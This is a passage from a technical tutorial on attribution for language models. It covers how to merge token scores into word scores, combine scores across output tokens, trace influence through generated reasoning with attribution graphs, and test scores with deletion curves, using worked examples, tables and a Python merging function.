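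| Largest absolute value, sign kept | $\phi_m$, where $m$ has the largest $\lvert\phi_i\rvert$ in $W$ | 0.9 | first | 1.8 |

"Waiter" scores 0.5 under every rule because it is a single token. "Unhelpful" scores more than three times as much as "waiter", the same, or a third as much, depending on the rule. With the signed mean, "unhelpful" scores lower than "and".

Only the signed sum keeps the total at 1.4, because it counts every token's score once, with its own sign. This matters for methods whose scores add up to a meaningful quantity. The raw scores of *DePass*, for instance, add up exactly to the logit, so the signed sum of "Catal" and "onia" is the share of the logit that *DePass* assigns to "Catalonia". Ghosh summed Shapley values for the same reason.

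Taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign ignores the word's other tokens, and the result can change abruptly. If the score of "help" fell from −0.89 to −0.91, the score of "unhelpful" would drop from 0.9 to −0.91, and the word would appear to be strong evidence against "rude". The signed sum would fall only from 0.21 to 0.19.

Some studies use simpler rules. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compares attribution scores with words that people have marked as relevant, and gives each word the highest of its token scores. If scores are signed, this leaves out negative scores, which count against the output, unless every token in the word has one. Sarti and colleagues used the first token's score when an occupation in their Turkish sentences had several tokens, as "bilim insanı" (scientist) does. Using the first token's score would give "unhelpful" 0.9, but only because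 its most influential token comes first.

### How the number of tokens affects the score

The merging rule also determines whether splitting a word into more tokens raises or lowers its score. The middle columns of the next table show the average absolute score of a word that contributes nothing, assuming each token's score is an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column shows the score of a four-token word in which one token scores 0.9 and the others score zero.

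| Rule | No influence, one token | No influence, four tokens | One decisive token out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.225 |
| Signed mean | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
| Largest absolute value, sign kept | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

Summing absolute values inflates the scores of words with more tokens, because every error counts as positive. Rare words, names and misspelt words have the most tokens, so they tend to rank too high. Capitalization can also matter. In Llama 2, "hawaii" has twice as many tokens as "Hawaii", which would double the part of its score that comes from errors.

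Averaging avoids this but dilutes the score of a decisive token. If "unhelpful" were split into three tokens and "un" carried all the evidence, the word would receive only a third of that token's score, whereas a one-token word with the same evidence would keep the full score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also averages token scores to score sentences, so one decisive token counts four times as much in a sentence of 10 tokens as in a sentence of 40.

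Errors in the signed sum also grow with the number of tokens, but more slowly, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The maximum grows too, because a word with more tokens has more chances to include one with a high score by accident. The maximum therefore still depends on how a tokenizer splits words, although *Learning to Explain* claims that taking it makes the paper's evaluation independent of the split. Taking the maximum does ensure that all methods score the same units.

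These differences affect the words readers are most likely to notice. Ghosh listed the words that most influenced two models that detect biased news, including "heartlessness" and "flippantly". Tokenizers probably split such long and uncommon words, so the merging rule affects their rank more than it affects the rank of a word like "bad".

### Choosing a merging rule

Each rule answers a different question about the word.

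| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| How much did the word raise or lower the target overall? | signed sum |
| Which words had the largest overall effect in either direction? | absolute value of the signed sum |
| How much did the word's tokens do in total, including effects that cancelled? | sum of absolute values |
| How strong was a typical token in the word? | mean of absolute values |
| What was the word's overall effect per token? | signed mean |
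| Does the word contain a token with a large effect? | largest absolute value, sign kept |

The signed sum is the best default for signed scores because most people who look at a word's score want to know what the word contributed. The largest absolute value is useful for finding a possible trigger in a long prompt, where missing a decisive token is worse than ranking a word too high.

If the token scores are already unsigned, their sum is a sum of absolute values and has the length effect described above. For lengths of gradients, there is a more natural alternative. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for token $i$. The length of the gradient for the whole word is

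$$\|g_W\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in W} \|g_i\|_2^2}.$$

A word's score can be the Euclidean norm of its tokens' gradient lengths, so two tokens with lengths of 3 and 4 give the word a score of 5. This score measures how sensitive the target is to a small change in all the word's embeddings together. It still grows with the number of tokens, but a word of four tokens with equal gradient lengths scores only twice as high as one of those tokens alone. Inseq (2023) includes this norm among its functions for merging scores.

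When each token has a score for every embedding dimension, merging the tokens into a word before reducing those scores to one number can give a different result from reducing first. The order doesn't matter if both steps are signed sums, but it does for a rule such as taking the largest absolute value. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (0.5, −0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). Their lengths are 0.64 and 0.61, so reducing first and then taking the larger number gives 0.64. Merging first takes the largest absolute value in each dimension, which gives (0.5, 0.6), a vector with a length of 0.78. That vector mixes entries from both tokens and doesn't describe either of them.

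### Treating the word as one feature

Instead of merging token scores, a perturbation method can remove all the tokens of a word at once and score the word directly:

$$\phi_W = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus W}).$$

This distinction doesn't matter for gradient × input and ordinary integrated gradients. These methods compute a score for every number in the embeddings, and a word's contribution is the sum of its scores whether or not the analyst groups its tokens. For leave-one-out, removing the whole word can give a very different result from merging its token scores. The next table shows three ways a target of 1 could depend on a word's two tokens.

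| How the target depends on the tokens | Scores when removing each alone | Signed sum | Score when removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token adds 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either token is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The target needs both tokens | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either token alone is enough to predict the target, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero, and no merging rule can recover the correct word score from two zeros. This could easily happen with a name, for example if a model recognises "Catalonia" from "Catal" alone and can also guess it from "onia" and the rest of the sentence. The name would then look unimportant. When the target needs both tokens, the signed sum counts the same effect twice. The maximum would be correct there, but it would give only 0.5 when each token adds half.

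Removing part of a word can also create a different word. Miglani and colleagues mention a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Deleting "sp" leaves "ending", so the score would measure the effect of the new word as well as the loss of the old one. If the analyst instead replaces all of "unhelpful" with another adjective, such as "tall", the sentence remains grammatical, and the score measures how much higher the logit of "rude" is with "unhelpful" than with "tall".

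The Captum library lets users define words, phrases or sentences as single features, and group separate features that belong together. Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping a city with its state, and the name "Dave" with the pronoun "His", because such pairs are often highly correlated. If only the name were changed, the pronoun would still indicate a man.

Whole-word removal also needs fewer runs, but it doesn't show which part of the word mattered. An analyst who wants that detail without many more runs can score whole words first, then score tokens only inside the most important words. MExGen also works from coarse to fine. Evidence that appears in two different words remains a problem.

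### Shapley values for whole words

Shapley values handle repeated evidence better, but they depend on whether the players are tokens or words. Suppose any one of three tokens is enough to raise the target from 0 to 1. Tokens $a$ and $b$ form one word, and token $c$ is a word by itself. In a random order of the three tokens, whichever comes first gets all the credit. Each token therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the signed sum gives the two-token word 2/3. If the players are words, each of the two comes first half the time, so the two-token word gets 1/2.

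Both calculations distribute a total of 1, but the token version gives the word a larger share because it is split into two tokens. If the tokenizer split the word into $k$ tokens, each of which was enough on its own, the word's summed score would be $k/(k+1)$, which is 3/4 for three tokens and 9/10 for nine. The signed sum therefore increases with the number of tokens here, even when the token scores contain no errors.

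Owen values, an extension of Shapley values to players who belong to groups, give token scores that agree with the word scores.

1. Put the words in a random order.
2. Put the tokens within each word in a random order.
3. Add the tokens in that order, finishing each word before starting the next, and credit each token with the change in the target.
4. Average each token's credits over all such orders.

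In the example, the two-token word comes before $c$ in half of the orderings, and $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to come first within the word. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for $a$, 1/4 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$. The values for $a$ and $b$ add up to 1/2, which is the Shapley value of the whole word.

This works for any target. Let $M$ be the set of all $m$ words, $R$ the words that come before word $W$, and $T_R$ all the tokens in those words. Let $S$ be the tokens of $W$ that come before token $i$. With $v$ as the target when only the listed tokens are present, the Owen value of token $i$ is

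$$\psi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{W\}} \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\, \big[v(T_R \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(T_R \cup S)\big].$$

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $R$ come before $W$, and the second is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ within the word. In any single order, the tokens of $W$ enter one after another, so the changes they cause add up to the effect of adding the whole word. Averaging this total over all the orders gives the word's Shapley value.

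An analyst who needs only word scores can compute Shapley values with words as the players. The waiter prompt then has 32 subsets instead of 128. Owen values are worth the extra runs when the chart should also show the pieces of a word. Both methods assume that words deserve equal treatment, which is a choice the analyst makes about the explanation rather than a fact about the model.

### Evidence from speech models

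In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared merged scores with whole-word perturbation. They trained wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, nine times on the same data with different random seeds. The models identified the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the action, object and location in a spoken command. All were at least 99% accurate and almost always agreed, so Shen and colleagues expected a reliable attribution method to highlight the same parts of a recording in every model.

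The study tested two gradient methods (saliency and integrated gradients) and two perturbation methods (LIME and leave-one-out). To get word scores, it used a separate program to find where each word started and ended in the recording, then averaged the fine-grained scores within each word. For all 36 pairs of models, it measured the overlap between the top 20% of scores from the two models, averaged over the recordings.

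For the spoken commands, the overlap never exceeded 0.6 with merged scores, even though a few words determine the answer, which should make agreement good. The overlap was much higher when LIME and leave-one-out perturbed whole words instead, though less so for the location than for the action and object. No combination of settings was consistently reliable for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole recording.

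Shen and colleagues think the fine-grained scores were unreliable because each tiny piece of sound has a small, noisy effect and carries much the same information as its neighbours. Averaging the scores apparently didn't fix this. The perturbation methods used spans of at least 10 milliseconds, so a half-second spoken word could contain 50 of them, while a written word usually has one to four tokens. Perturbing whole words is therefore likely to help less for text.

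The experiment also tested only averages within words, so it doesn't show whether signed sums would have agreed better. Agreement between models, like agreement across translations, doesn't prove the scores are faithful. The results are still a reason to prefer whole-word perturbation when a task depends on particular words and the analyst has enough compute for the runs.

### Library defaults

Two current libraries would rank "unhelpful" differently in the waiter prompt because their default merging rules differ. Inseq's rule would give the word a score of 0.9 and put it first, while Interpreto's default for gradient methods would give it 0.17 and put it third.

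Inseq has a separate function for merging tokens into words. As of September 2025, the function kept the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign, so the scores 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 became −0.7. By default, it looked for the marker "▁". If it found none, it printed a warning and left all the tokens separate, so users of GPT-2 or Llama 3 had to specify "Ġ" themselves. BERT users had to specify both "##" and that this marker indicates the continuation of a word.

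The function has the problems with markers described above. In a Chinese sentence with a single "▁" at the start, nearly all the tokens would merge into one word. The code also appears to leave out the last token of a text when that token continues a word, so the last merged word also needs checking.

Inseq's rule keeps the sign of the score it selects, but the scores it merges are often all positive. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq* lists a change in version 0.3.3 that made the L2 norm the default for reducing gradient scores, including integrated gradients. The library then scales the scores so that they add up to 1 at each generation step. Because these scores are all positive, merging picks the largest, and the word scores add up to less than 1 whenever a merged word has more than one token with a nonzero score. To get signed word scores, the user has to select a sum for both the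 reduction and the merging, and also turn off the scaling if the total should match the change in the target.

Sarti and colleagues released version 0.7.0 with new merging functions in February 2026, and version 0.7.1 followed in March. Users of these versions should check the defaults before relying on them.

The *API* documentation of Interpreto, a newer attribution library, lists five merging rules for gradient methods: mean, maximum, minimum, sum and "signed max", which seems to be the same as Inseq's rule. Perturbation methods don't need a rule, because the library perturbs whole words or sentences when the user selects those units. At the token level, users can include or exclude special tokens.

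Interpreto's pages for gradients (*Saliency*) and integrated gradients both give words as the default unit and the mean as the default merging rule, but Jourdan and Poché's *Interpreto attribution tutorial* describes tokens as the default unit. According to the general documentation, the library multiplies gradients by the input only if the user asks for it, while the saliency page says it does so by default. It is safest to set the unit, the rule and this multiplication explicitly, and to report all three.

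### Code for the recommended procedure

The following Python function uses character spans to map tokens to words, then sums the signed token scores for each word. The optional arguments `begin` and `end` mark the user's text within a chat template.

```python
import re

WORD = re.compile(r"\d+(?:[.,]\d+)+|\w+(?:['’-]\w+)*|[^\w\s]")

def merge_scores(text, spans, scores, begin=0, end=None):
    end = len(text) if end is None else end
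    assert len(spans) == len(scores)

    # the tokens must cover every character except spaces
    covered = {i for a, b in spans for i in range(a, b)}
    assert all(text[i].isspace() or i in covered
               for i in range(begin, end))

    # find the words, then join any that share a token
    units = [m.span() for m in WORD.finditer(text, begin, end)]
    for a, b in spans:
        hit = [k for k, (s, e) in enumerate(units) if s < b and a < e]
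        if len(hit) > 1:
            joined = (units[hit[0]][0], units[hit[-1]][1])
            units[hit[0]:hit[-1] + 1] = [joined]

    # add up the signed scores
    totals, other = [0.0] * len(units), 0.0
    for (a, b), score in zip(spans, scores):
        hit = [k for k, (s, e) in enumerate(units) if s < b and a < e]
        if hit:
            totals[hit[0]] += score
        else:
            other += score      # special tokens, template, spaces

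    assert abs(sum(totals) + other - sum(scores)) < 1e-6
    return [(text[s:e], t) for (s, e), t in zip(units, totals)], other
```

With a tokenizer from the Transformers library that supports character spans, the call looks like this:

```python
enc = tokenizer(text, return_offsets_mapping=True)
words, other = merge_scores(text, enc["offset_mapping"], scores)
```

For a chat prompt, `text` should be the complete text with the chat template already applied. The tokenizer call then also needs `add_special_tokens=False`, or the tokenizer may add a second beginning-of-text token. The tokens must match those that the attribution method scored, in the same order.

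For the waiter prompt, the function returns 0.1 for "The", 0.5 for "waiter", 0.1 for "was", 0.5 for "unhelpful" and 0.2 for "and". If the prompt had a beginning-of-text token, the function would put its score in `other`. The scores should be ordinary Python numbers because rounding in lower-precision formats could trigger the last check.

The pattern in `WORD` suits English and similar languages, but it treats an unbroken run of Chinese characters as one word. It also splits Hindi words, because Python doesn't count many Hindi vowel signs as letters. For such languages, the analyst should create `units` from the spans that a word segmenter returns. The rest of the function can stay the same.

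## Combining scores across several output tokens

Readers usually want to know why a model wrote a word, a sentence or a whole answer, any of which may take several tokens. The attribution matrix has a separate column for each output token, so the analyst has to combine columns or choose a single target that covers all the tokens.

### Output words with several tokens

Suppose the model continues the waiter prompt with "impolite", which its tokenizer splits into "im" and "polite". The probability of the word is the probability of "im" times the probability of "polite" after "im". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a word with the tokens $y_a, \dots, y_b$,

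$$\log P(y_a, \dots, y_b \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{a-1}) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Strictly, this is the probability that the text continues with these tokens, which could also be the start of "impoliteness".

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values are all linear in the target, so explaining the sum gives the same signed scores as explaining each token and adding the results. The baseline must be the same at every step, and "im" should stay fixed in the context because it belongs to the output being explained. The rule works only for log-probabilities, because probabilities multiply and the sum of two logits doesn't determine how probable the word is.

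Suppose the input word "waiter" scores 0.4 for the output token "im" and −0.3 for the next token, "polite". The second score can be negative because "im" might also begin "impatient". The signed sum is 0.1 and the sum of absolute values is 0.7. If the scores come from leave-one-out, "waiter" makes "im" about 1.49 times as probable and "polite" after it about 0.74 times as probable. The whole word "impolite" becomes about 1.11 times as probable, which is $e^{0.1}$. The absolute sum shows only that "waiter" affected both steps.

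Norms don't add in this way. If "waiter" is a single token with the vectors (0.3, 0.1) for "im" and (−0.2, −0.1) for "polite", their norms add up to 0.54, but the vectors add up to (0.1, 0), whose norm is 0.1. An analyst who wants an unsigned score for the output word should therefore add the vectors before taking the norm.

By default, the Inseq library would instead give "waiter" 0.4, the score with the larger absolute value. It also multiplies the tokens' probabilities and adds their cross-entropies, as the chain rule of probability requires.

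### Explaining only the first token

A simpler option is to explain only the first token of the output word. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* did this with GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. The study scored the ten words before each word of a recorded story, then used the scores to predict the brain activity of people who had heard it. For the gradient methods, the target was the logit of the first token of the word the listeners heard next. The study summed the token scores within each input word.

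Scoring only the first token works well if that token nearly determines the rest of the word. Suppose "Catal" has a probability of 0.2 and "onia" has a probability of 0.98 after it. Removing an important input word lowers these to 0.02 and 0.97. The input word then scores 2.30 for "Catal" and only 0.01 for "onia", so ignoring the second token changes almost nothing.

When a model outputs a name as several tokens, the later tokens often depend mainly on the first, because few words begin with it and the model has seen the pieces together many times in training. The first token stays in the context when the analyst removes an input word, so the model can still use it to predict the rest of the name. The input word may have been the reason for the whole name, but only the scores for the first token show this.

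The shortcut fails when many words share the first token. In Llama 2, "northeastern" begins with the token "n", and explaining "n" does little to show why the model wrote "northeastern" instead of "northern". Prefixes and numbers cause the same problem. "Im" doesn't distinguish "impolite" from "impatient", and the first digit of a year doesn't determine the remaining digits.

An empty first token is the extreme case, since it may show only that a space comes next. When a word began with one, the brain study explained the second token instead. The summed log-probability needs no such exception, because the empty token is one more term in the sum. The shortcut probably had little effect on the study's results, because spoken stories consist mostly of common words that take one token.

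### One target for a whole answer

The same sum works for a complete answer. When a user gives Captum a text to explain, the library scores the input against the sum of the log-probabilities of that text's tokens. Captum can also return a separate set of scores for each output token. Miglani and colleagues describe this method, and their example about Dave's hobbies shows how much the scores for the whole text and for individual tokens can differ. The totals in this table are calculated from the unrounded scores.

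| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

"Palm Coast" has by far the largest absolute sum, but its signed sum is close to zero because it favours golf and counts against hiking. "Lawyer" has the highest signed sum but the fourth-highest absolute sum. The city hardly changed the probability of the three hobbies taken together, but it strongly affected which of them was likely. A single target for the whole text would have hidden this, so it helps to check the separate columns before relying on the total.

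A single target also gives long passages more weight. If an answer has 400 tokens of reasoning and a two-token final result, only two of the 402 terms come from the result, so the scores mostly explain the reasoning, including its wording and layout.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used summed log-probabilities to test whether the same words in a multiple-choice question influenced both a model's answer and the explanation it then gave. The study used two Llama 3 models and left out punctuation and formatting tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of common-sense questions, the integrated gradients scores for the answer and the explanation had an average rank correlation of 0.42 but a cosine similarity of only 0.02.

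Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separated good explanations from bad ones more clearly, and they say cosine similarity is sensitive to the scale of the scores. But overall scale can't be the reason, because multiplying every score in one text by the same number leaves the cosine unchanged. A few very large scores are a more likely cause. They also found that training the models to raise this agreement with one attribution method didn't raise it with another, so the result depends on the method as well as the model.

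### Why columns are hard to compare

The other approach is to compute the columns first and then combine them. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging over the output words as the simplest rule, but warns that scores for different output words aren't inherently comparable. It cites *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues), which observed that function words such as "the" and "is" often have disproportionately larger scores than nouns and verbs. A plain average could therefore mostly explain the grammar of the answer.

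The warning seems to concern function words in the output. In the brain study, function words in the input tended to score low, and interjections scored highest. The two findings are compatible because a function word can have a large column as an output and still matter little as an input.

With a complete method, a column's total is the change in that token's target from the baseline. The total is large if the input made the token much more likely, and close to zero if the token was just as likely at the baseline. For signed scores of log-probabilities, these differences are meaningful and the columns can be added. Adding them is less justified for logits, which can all rise together without changing any probability. Gradient lengths have no fixed total.

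Dividing each column by its total gives every output token the same weight. The following example uses invented scores and omits the other input words.

| Input word | Score for "rude" | Score for "." | Sum | Share for "rude" | Share for "." | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unhelpful | 3.00 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| waiter | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

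"Unhelpful" scores almost three times as high as "waiter" before normalisation, but "waiter" ranks first afterwards. The full stop's column decides the new ranking, even though the two words hardly affected that token. Normalising prevents one column from dominating, but it hides how much the input mattered for each output token, so an analyst who normalises should also report the original column totals.

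When scores are signed, a column's total may be close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the scores. For example, 1.0 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by the total turns them into 10 and −9. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this problem and keeps the signs.

Wu and colleagues use a more elaborate rule for gradient × input. They divide each column by its largest score, multiply by 10 and set every value of 2 or less to zero. For each input word, they then divide the sum of its values, $\|a\|_1$, by the norm $\|a\|_5 = (\sum_m |a_m|^5)^{1/5}$.

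The last step removes most of the information about the size of the values. An input word with a value of 10 for one output word and zero for the rest scores 10/10 = 1, and it would also score 1 if the single value were 3. If the value is 3 for four output words, the score rises to about 3.03. The score therefore measures how widely a word's influence is spread over the answer and depends little on how strong that influence is.

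The rule can still help find relevant passages. In one of their case studies, a small classifier judged whether a model had answered a reading question correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 56.9 when it was given the whole paragraph, 64.1 with the sentences that scored highest under this rule and 67.6 with sentences chosen by people. The study didn't compare the rule with a plain sum of the columns, so the gain may not come from the normalisation.

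### Influence that passes through earlier output

Summing each prompt token's scores over the answer's tokens leaves out the scores of earlier generated tokens. This matters most when the analyst wants to explain only the end of a long answer. Suppose a model writes "12 + 30 = 42" and then "The answer is 42". Masking "12" in the prompt may hardly change the probability of the final "42", because the model can copy it from the calculation it has already written.

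For a complete answer, the summed log-probability doesn't have this gap. It compares how likely the model is to write the entire text with and without the word, and the word's influence on the calculation is already part of the sum. The gap appears when the target covers the final result $a$ but holds the reasoning $r$ fixed. The probability of the result over all possible reasoning is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

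To estimate how a prompt word affects this probability, the analyst can remove the word, generate many complete new answers with the model, and count how often the result stays the same. This has to be repeated for every word. An approximation that takes less computation is to follow the shares in the attribution matrix.

Take an output of two tokens. At step 1, a prompt word has a share of 0.8 and the rest of the prompt has 0.2. At step 2, the first output token has a share of 0.9 and the prompt word has 0.1. The prompt word's direct share at step 2 is therefore 0.1. It also gets 0.8 of the first output token's 0.9, which gives a total share of

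$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

The rest of the prompt gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. From the direct share alone, an analyst would conclude that the word barely mattered at step 2.

The calculation assumes that influence passes from one token to the next in fixed proportions, which isn't always true. For example, the word "forty" in a prompt might lead the model to write "40" and then "%". If "forty" has a share of 0.8 in "40", and "40" has a share of 0.9 in "%", then "forty" gets an indirect share of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in "%". But "forty" only determined which number the model wrote, and the model would probably have written "%" after any other number too.

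### Attribution graphs

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) applies this calculation to whole answers. In its framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), each token is a point in a graph and each share is a link from an earlier token to a later one.

1. Score the prompt and all earlier output for each generated token, with any attribution method. Call the score of token $j$ for token $t$ $T_{t,j}$.
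2. Set negative scores to zero and divide by the total, so that the shares for each generated token add up to 1:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\max(0, T_{t,j})}{\sum_k \max(0, T_{t,k})}.$$

3. Go through the generated tokens in order. For each token $t$ and prompt token $p$, add the direct share to the shares that pass through earlier output:

$$Y_{t,p} = A_{t,p} + \sum_{j} A_{t,j}\, Y_{j,p},$$

where $j$ runs over the generated tokens before $t$.

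4. Add up the total shares for the output tokens of interest.

The third step is equivalent to $Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$, where $A^k$ covers all paths with $k$ links. The series ends because no link goes backwards.

The paper also gives a formula for a single output token, which replaces the total $Y_{j,p}$ in the third step with the direct share $A_{j,p}$. This formula must be applied repeatedly to include longer paths. If a third token in the example above has a share of 0.9 from the second token and 0.1 from the prompt word, the full calculation gives the prompt word 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.838. Applying the single-token formula once gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

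Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a prompt word counted against the output. The paper defends this choice by arguing that negative shares would change sign repeatedly along a path and could grow without limit or erase real influence. CAGE also normalises each output token's shares to sum to 1, and all of that credit eventually goes to prompt tokens, even for a word that the model wrote largely from memory. The paper describes the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

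Its experiments use sentences instead of tokens. The paper scores each pair of sentences by averaging the scores of all tokens in the earlier sentence for all tokens in the later one. If the sentences have 10 and 20 tokens, a single decisive link with a score of 1 adds only 0.005 to the pair's score. Perturbation methods avoid this dilution because they replace a whole sentence at once. The graph also omits influence within a sentence, since links run only from earlier sentences to later ones.

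### How much the graph improves the scores

The paper tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. It replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. RISE is the area under the curve of that probability as sentences are replaced, so lower values are better. The table shows averages for Qwen3 8B on MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts, and on Facts, where the output repeats statements from the prompt. "Direct" means adding up only the prompt's direct scores. Context length probing measures how the whole predicted distribution changes when text is missing.

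| Attribution method | MorehopQA, direct | MorehopQA, CAGE | Facts, direct | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Leave-one-out on sentences | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

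CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, four models and two measures. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on mathematics problems. The gains varied widely and were about 25% for ReAGent and leave-one-out in this table, but negligible for context length probing on Facts.

A second test used mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. The paper counted how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This is weaker evidence, because the measure rewards even scores. If a problem has three necessary sentences and two irrelevant ones, an equal share for each necessary sentence is one third, so anything from 0.17 to 0.5 counts. Giving all five sentences 0.2 therefore earns full marks. Passing influence through a graph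 tends to spread the scores out, which could raise the result even if the method doesn't identify the right sentences.

The paper also tested the scores without normalisation on 100 MorehopQA examples. With leave-one-out on Qwen3 8B, removing it raised RISE, where lower is better, from 0.186 to 0.212, still better than the 0.241 for direct scores. With attention × integrated gradients, RISE improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, so the paper's claim that removing the normalisation consistently makes the scores worse is too strong. On Qwen3 14B, leave-one-out without normalisation did slightly worse than direct scores.

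### Long reasoning

CAGE needs a column for every generated token, including all the reasoning before the answer. For 1,000 tokens, integrated gradients with 20 steps would take 20,000 backward passes. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace to reduce this computation, and reports that it runs over 130 times as fast as existing methods. FlashTrace traces importance back through the reasoning in a few rounds, and even one round made the scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows direct and indirect influence in models that read images as well as text.

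*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to a single target for the whole answer. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with end-of-text tokens in place of the words to be scored, keeping the answer fixed. It then works backwards through the network, using the average slope between the two runs where a gradient would use the slope at the actual input. For the function $\min(1, u)$ with $u$ going from 0 to 2, the gradient at 2 is zero, but the average slope is 0.5. The signed token scores sum to the change in the answer's log-probability, so the analyst can add them to score words or sentences. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the answer's length.

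Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on Qwen3 8B, using RISE, where lower scores are better. DeltaTrace had the best average on ten of the 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace. Six of the tasks involved key-value pairs hidden among distracting text. FlashTrace did better on the three with questions about several keys (0.352 against 0.429 for eight keys), while DeltaTrace did better on the three with questions about several values of one key (0.116 against 0.183 for eight values).

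The test measured the probability of the full reasoning and answer, which is the quantity DeltaTrace explains. FlashTrace might do better in a test of the final answer alone, where influence through the reasoning matters most.

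## Testing the word scores and recognising errors

Analysts test whether word scores are faithful by changing the prompt and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict. Merging needs separate checks, because accurate token scores can still produce misleading word scores.

### Deletion tests

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, describe the usual tests for a fixed reply. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring words, $x_{\setminus T_k}$ the prompt without them and $x_{T_k}$ the prompt with only these words left. Then

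$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{T_k}).$$

High comprehensiveness means the output depended on these words. Sufficiency should be low, because a small drop means the words are nearly enough to produce the output by themselves.

A deletion curve repeats the removal for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. In the waiter prompt, the first set of signed token scores gives word scores of 1.1 for "unhelpful", 0.5 for "waiter", 0.2 for "and", and 0.1 each for "The" and "was". Suppose the analyst masks whole words in that order, then in a random order, and records the logit of "rude" (invented numbers).

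| Words removed | Ranked order | Logit | Random order | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 6.0 | (none) | 6.0 |
| 1 | unhelpful | 4.7 | was | 5.9 |
| 2 | waiter | 4.2 | and | 5.8 |
| 3 | and | 4.1 | The | 5.7 |
| 4 | The | 4.0 | waiter | 5.1 |
| 5 | was | 4.0 | unhelpful | 4.0 |

For $n$ words, with $f_k$ as the target after $k$ removals, the area under the curve is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{f_0 + f_n}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} f_k\right).$$

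The area is 4.4 for the ranked order and 5.5 for the random one. A smaller area is better because it means the target fell early. Some studies instead report the average drop, where larger is better. It is 1.8 for the ranked order and 0.7 for the random one. A single random order may do well by chance, so the comparison should use the average of many random orders.

The table also gives both measures for the top word, "unhelpful". Removing it lowers the logit by 1.3, which is its comprehensiveness. After four removals in the random order, only "unhelpful" is left and the logit is 5.1, so its sufficiency is 0.9.

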